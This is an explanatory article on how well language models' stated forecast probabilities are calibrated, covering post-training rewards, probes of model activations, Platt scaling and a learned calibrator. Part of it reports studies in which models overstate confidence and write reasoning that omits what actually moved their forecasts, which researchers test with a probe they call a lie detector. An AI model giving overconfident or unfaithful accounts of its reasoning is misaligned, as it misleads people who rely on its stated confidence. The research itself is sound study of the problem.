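A model can be perfectly calibrated about the next word and still make miscalibrated forecasts. Suppose half of the articles about a certain kind of election give the favorite a 90% chance and the other half give 70%, but favorites win only 65% of the time. Such a model will write "90%" half the time and "70%" half the time, so its forecasts, like those in the articles, will be 15 points too high on average.

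A commenter on dynomight's blog post *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023) made a similar argument. The commenter suggested that a model trained on representative stories might produce endings in realistic proportions if it continued a story about the coalition many times. But it doesn't follow that a probability the model writes down would be calibrated.

The post itself tested the post-trained GPT-4 on 5,000 questions from Manifold. Events that the model gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time. The test is weak evidence about world events because many of the questions were personal or meaningless, such as one that read "test question". It also didn't include a pretrained model for comparison, so it can't show which stage of training caused the overconfidence.

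### What post-training rewards

Training on human preferences rewards answers that raters like, which is not a proper score. Many newer models also learn from problems with answers that a program can check, and get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model can choose between two answers, and the first has a 60% chance of being right. If it gives the first answer with probability $\pi$, its expected reward is

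$$0.6\pi+0.4(1-\pi)=0.4+0.2\pi$$

The expected reward is highest at $\pi=1$, so training pushes the model to give the first answer every time, although that answer is right only 60% of the time. The answer's probability and its frequency over repeated samples then both overstate how often it is right. The reward doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so it doesn't encourage the model to state that confidence accurately either.

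Sarfati and colleagues cite recent work in which post-training improved accuracy but worsened calibration. They also cite two proposed remedies. Damani and colleagues add a Brier score for the stated confidence to the reward. Ma and colleagues train the reasoning and the confidence number separately, because the two goals can conflict. Turtel and colleagues also found, in an experiment with five proper scoring rules, that post-training can improve calibration, so the effect depends on what the training rewards.

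### Probes inside a forecasting model

A model can still be overconfident after training for forecasting. One example is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Eternis made by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens rewarded behavior. Sarfati and colleagues tested it on 302 open-ended questions, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing on a terror charge. The prompts usually included several news articles. The model answered each question ten times, each time giving its confidence in that answer.

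Answers with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. The model was nearly calibrated when its stated confidence was below 50%. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each answer was right, and ran similar tests on two general-purpose models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The AUC measures how well each number separates right answers from wrong ones.

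| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUC, stated | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The Eternis-Forecaster result doesn't establish Sarfati and colleagues' conclusion that overconfidence is more a failure of self-report than of self-knowledge. The probe discriminated no better than the stated confidence. Its only advantage was in calibration, which it had learned from the outcomes of tens of thousands of training questions. A formula fitted to the stated confidence on the same outcomes might have done as well, but the researchers didn't make that comparison for forecasts. They did for mathematics problems, with a model trained by Ma and colleagues' method. There, the corrected stated confidence had a slightly better ECE than the probe (0.125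 against 0.143), but the probe discriminated better.

The results for the two GLM models are stronger evidence, because a formula that keeps forecasts in the same order can't improve the AUC. But in some runs, the reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability that the probe could have used. Without those runs, the probe's lead in AUC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval includes zero. So at least in GLM-4.5-Air, the activations contained information about the model's chances of being right that was missing from its stated confidence.

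Probes may detect information about the question more than about the model's answer. A probe that read Eternis-Forecaster's activations before any reasoning predicted whether the model would be right with an AUC of about 0.76. The model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and only 26–33% of the time when they didn't, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the articles contained a strong candidate. *No Answer Needed* similarly found that probes given only the question predicted a model's accuracy better than its stated confidence did. *Reading Between the Tokens* used probes to forecast six national elections and found that the probes did better than the models' answers in some cases but not all.

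Both companies behind Sarfati and colleagues' paper have an interest in the result. Eternis built the forecaster, and Goodfire develops tools for studying the inside of neural networks. Goodfire's AI agent ran the experiments, with feedback and review from the researchers.

### Whether the written reasoning matches

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether Eternis-Forecaster's written reasoning shows what drives its forecasts. They removed news articles from the prompts one at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of them, the average stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt.

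Some of these 107 cases may be noise. Each average covered only three runs, so if the stated probability typically varied by seven points between runs, chance would produce about 460 shifts of that size. When a shift comes from chance and not from the missing article, there is no reason to expect the reasoning to change. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by text similarity, which can miss a small edit that reverses an argument.

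When researchers instead added an article with invented evidence, the model accepted and cited the evidence on 81% of 489 questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. The model was therefore very easy to mislead, though it usually disclosed that it had used the false article.

The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of these tests, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change. The researchers therefore call the probe a lie detector. But leaving out an influence is not the same as lying, and a probe applied to the same runs would also follow chance variation in the forecast.

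A larger version of the model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, seemed to settle most of its forecasts before reasoning. When the researchers made it answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions, and its stated confidence was strongly correlated with its usual confidence (rank correlation 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The written reasoning is therefore often weak evidence of how the model reached its forecast.

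### When a probed number deserves the name belief

A probe can predict outcomes without detecting anything like a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, each a matter of degree, for counting an internal quantity as belief-like.

Accuracy requires the quantity to match the truth on subjects where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims about future world events from this test because it needs unambiguous claims whose truth researchers already know. They also warn that accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, they examined probes that had classified simple statements with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to 40–60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that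 matched the truth only in the original sentences.

Coherence requires the extracted beliefs to obey the laws of probability and stay the same when the wording changes. Sarfati and colleagues didn't test this. Their probe estimates whether the answer in a particular run is right. The test would need a new probe that gives the probability of any claim, including both "the coalition will collapse" and "the coalition will survive".

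Uniformity requires one method of reading the activations to work across subjects, and the evidence for this is mixed. Eternis-Forecaster's probe had an ECE of 0.044 on the main test, 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions based on Al Jazeera's news. It was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence on all three. The probes in *No Answer Needed* worked across several sets of factual questions but did poorly on mathematical reasoning.

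The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the quantity when it produces its output. This criterion is the most important for deciding whether the quantity is a credence in the mentalist sense. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who altered activations that seemed to represent truth and checked whether the model's true-or-false answers changed. Sarfati and colleagues instead removed an article from the prompt. That could have changed the probe's estimate and the forecast separately, so the result doesn't show that the forecast depends on the quantity the probe measures. A stronger test would shift the activations towards "likely to be right" and check whether the model states higher confidence and bets more.

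### Platt scaling

Recalibration doesn't require any theory of what happens inside the model. One common method, Platt scaling, works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If $p$ is the old probability and $p'$ the new one, then

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

An analyst can recalibrate a model's forecasts by multiplying their natural log odds by $a$ and adding $b$, choosing the values that would have given the best logarithmic score on past questions. If $a=1.5$ and $b=0$, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%, because its odds are 4 to 1 and raising 4 to the power of 1.5 gives odds of 8 to 1. The same values turn 20% into 11%, which suits an underconfident model. For an overconfident model, an $a$ of 0.5 turns 80% into 67%. The constant $b$ moves every forecast in the same direction. A $b$ of −0.69 halves the odds, turning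 50% into 33%.

As long as $a$ is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. In Dai and colleagues' test, a version of Platt scaling reduced Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, while its AUC stayed at 0.723.

Their version multiplies the probability by $a$, instead of its log-odds. No choice of $a$ and $b$ then leaves every forecast unchanged, so the formula can make good forecasts worse. This may be why it slightly worsened the calibration of one of the specialized forecasting models they tested, raising its ECE from 0.046 to 0.061.

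### The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator

Dai and colleagues' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, uses a second language model with about a billion parameters. It reads the question and the first model's forecast, and produces a distribution over possible probabilities. In its simplest form this is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The corrected forecast is the mean,

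$$p'=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

and the spread shows how uncertain that forecast is. With parameters of 30 and 20 the mean is 60% and the standard deviation about 7 points. With 3 and 2 the mean is also 60%, but the standard deviation is 20 points.

A single yes-or-no outcome can't distinguish between these two distributions, since both give "yes" a 60% chance. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus. For Polymarket, which doesn't publish individual forecasts, they used the spread of prices over time. This is a looser substitute because news can move a price a lot even if traders agree throughout.

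The calibrator reduced Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and its ECE from 0.104 to 0.027. The simple formula achieved most of that improvement, reaching 0.129 and 0.034. Unlike the formula, the calibrator raised the AUC, from 0.723 to 0.742, because it takes the question as input and can correct two forecasts of 70% differently. The crowd's forecasts had a much better Brier score, 0.061, but for Polymarket they included prices from the whole time each question was open, so they could reflect later news.

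A version of the calibrator that was given only the question, and no forecast, scored 0.140. That is better than Claude's uncorrected forecasts, so some of the gain probably comes from learning how often each kind of question resolves yes.

The researchers also report that the calibrator's spread predicts errors better than the first model's stated confidence does. This is partly automatic, because forecasts near 50% have the largest expected squared errors and, for a given $\alpha+\beta$, a Beta distribution is also widest when its mean is near 50%.

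### A forecasting system with a written belief

Recalibration may help less when a system already uses search and market prices. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested this with the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. (Kevin Murphy is a computer scientist, not the meteorologist who decomposed the Brier score.) The system searches for up to ten steps and, after each one, records a probability, the evidence on both sides and the open questions. It then combines five independent runs.

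Murphy tried ordinary Platt scaling and a version in which $b$ could differ between sources, such as Polymarket and economic data series. In a backtest on ForecastBench questions, neither gave a statistically clear overall improvement when the system used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, the version with separate values of $b$ raised the Brier Index by 0.98 points when the system was given market prices and by 1.80 when it wasn't. If the index started at 70, a gain of 0.98 would lower the Brier score from 0.090 to about 0.084. Murphy suggests that the gain is smaller with market prices because forecasts made with a good price need less correction.

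The written probability looks like a credence, since the system can read it at the next step. Requiring a running summary that contains this probability and a list of evidence raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had no clear benefit with GPT-5.4. The gain with Gemini could have come from the list of evidence rather than the probability.

The system's probability can change widely within a run and between runs on the same question. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It didn't. In one run, the probability started at 50%, fell to 5%, then rose to 65% and stayed there for several searches. It dropped to 28% when the system submitted its forecast, without any new search result. The five runs averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

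### Training on outcomes, and what happens when the questions change

Reinforcement learning on resolved questions changes the model itself. Turtel and colleagues used it to train Future-as-a-label-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 questions written from news articles, with the logarithmic score as the reward. Dai and colleagues compared this model with three ways of correcting the forecasts of the ordinary Qwen3-32B. One of them, isotonic regression, replaces each forecast with the share of similar past forecasts whose events happened, while keeping the forecasts in order. The team fitted the corrections on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, then tested all the forecasts on later questions from those platforms and on 3,208 Kalshi questions.

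| Forecast | Brier score, original platforms | ECE, original platforms | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, uncorrected | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| With the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |

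On the original platforms, reinforcement learning improved the Brier score by 0.021, but isotonic regression achieved the same score without changing the model. On Kalshi, both recalibration formulas made the forecasts worse, and the model trained with reinforcement learning did worst.

The likely reason is that a different share of questions resolved yes. On the original platforms, corrected forecasts from every model were on the right side of 50% about 82–84% of the time, which suggests that most of those questions resolved no. In Nel's sample from Kalshi, 40% resolved yes. A formula that has learned to lower forecasts will lower them too far in that sample.

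Other researchers had more success when they trained Qwen3-8B on accuracy and the Brier score to produce OpenForecaster-8B. The training improved forecasts on both sets of questions, lowering the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.157 on the original platforms and from 0.258 to 0.244 on Kalshi.

A change in subject can cause the same problem even if the overall share of questions that resolve yes stays the same. Suppose a model gives 70% to many questions, half about elections and half about legislation. The events happen in 80% of the election questions and 40% of the legislation questions, so a formula fitted on both will turn 70% into 60%. On a new set with only election questions, the corrected forecasts are 20 points too low, compared with 10 points for the originals.

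### A corrected number and an unchanged model

Correcting a forecast after a model produces it can improve calibration without changing any credence behind the forecast. Suppose a company's model puts the chance of a recession at 80%, and a formula corrects this to 67% for a report. If the same model also drafts the company's hiring plan, the plan will still reflect whatever led the model to write 80%. With the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a different model produces the final number, so that number could be well calibrated even if the first model had no credence at all.

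Reinforcement learning could also affect the hiring plan, because it changes the network. But a reward that scores only the stated probability does not directly train the model to act on that probability. Researchers could test whether training changes the model's decisions by offering it the same bets before and after.

Recalibration can also make consistent forecasts inconsistent. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance when asked whether a party will win and a 20% chance when asked whether it will lose, and a formula with $a=1$ halves the odds of every "yes" because most past questions resolved no. The two forecasts become 67% and 11%, which add up to 78%. An analyst can keep them consistent by recalibrating only the forecast for the question worded like the past ones and subtracting the result from 100% to get the other.
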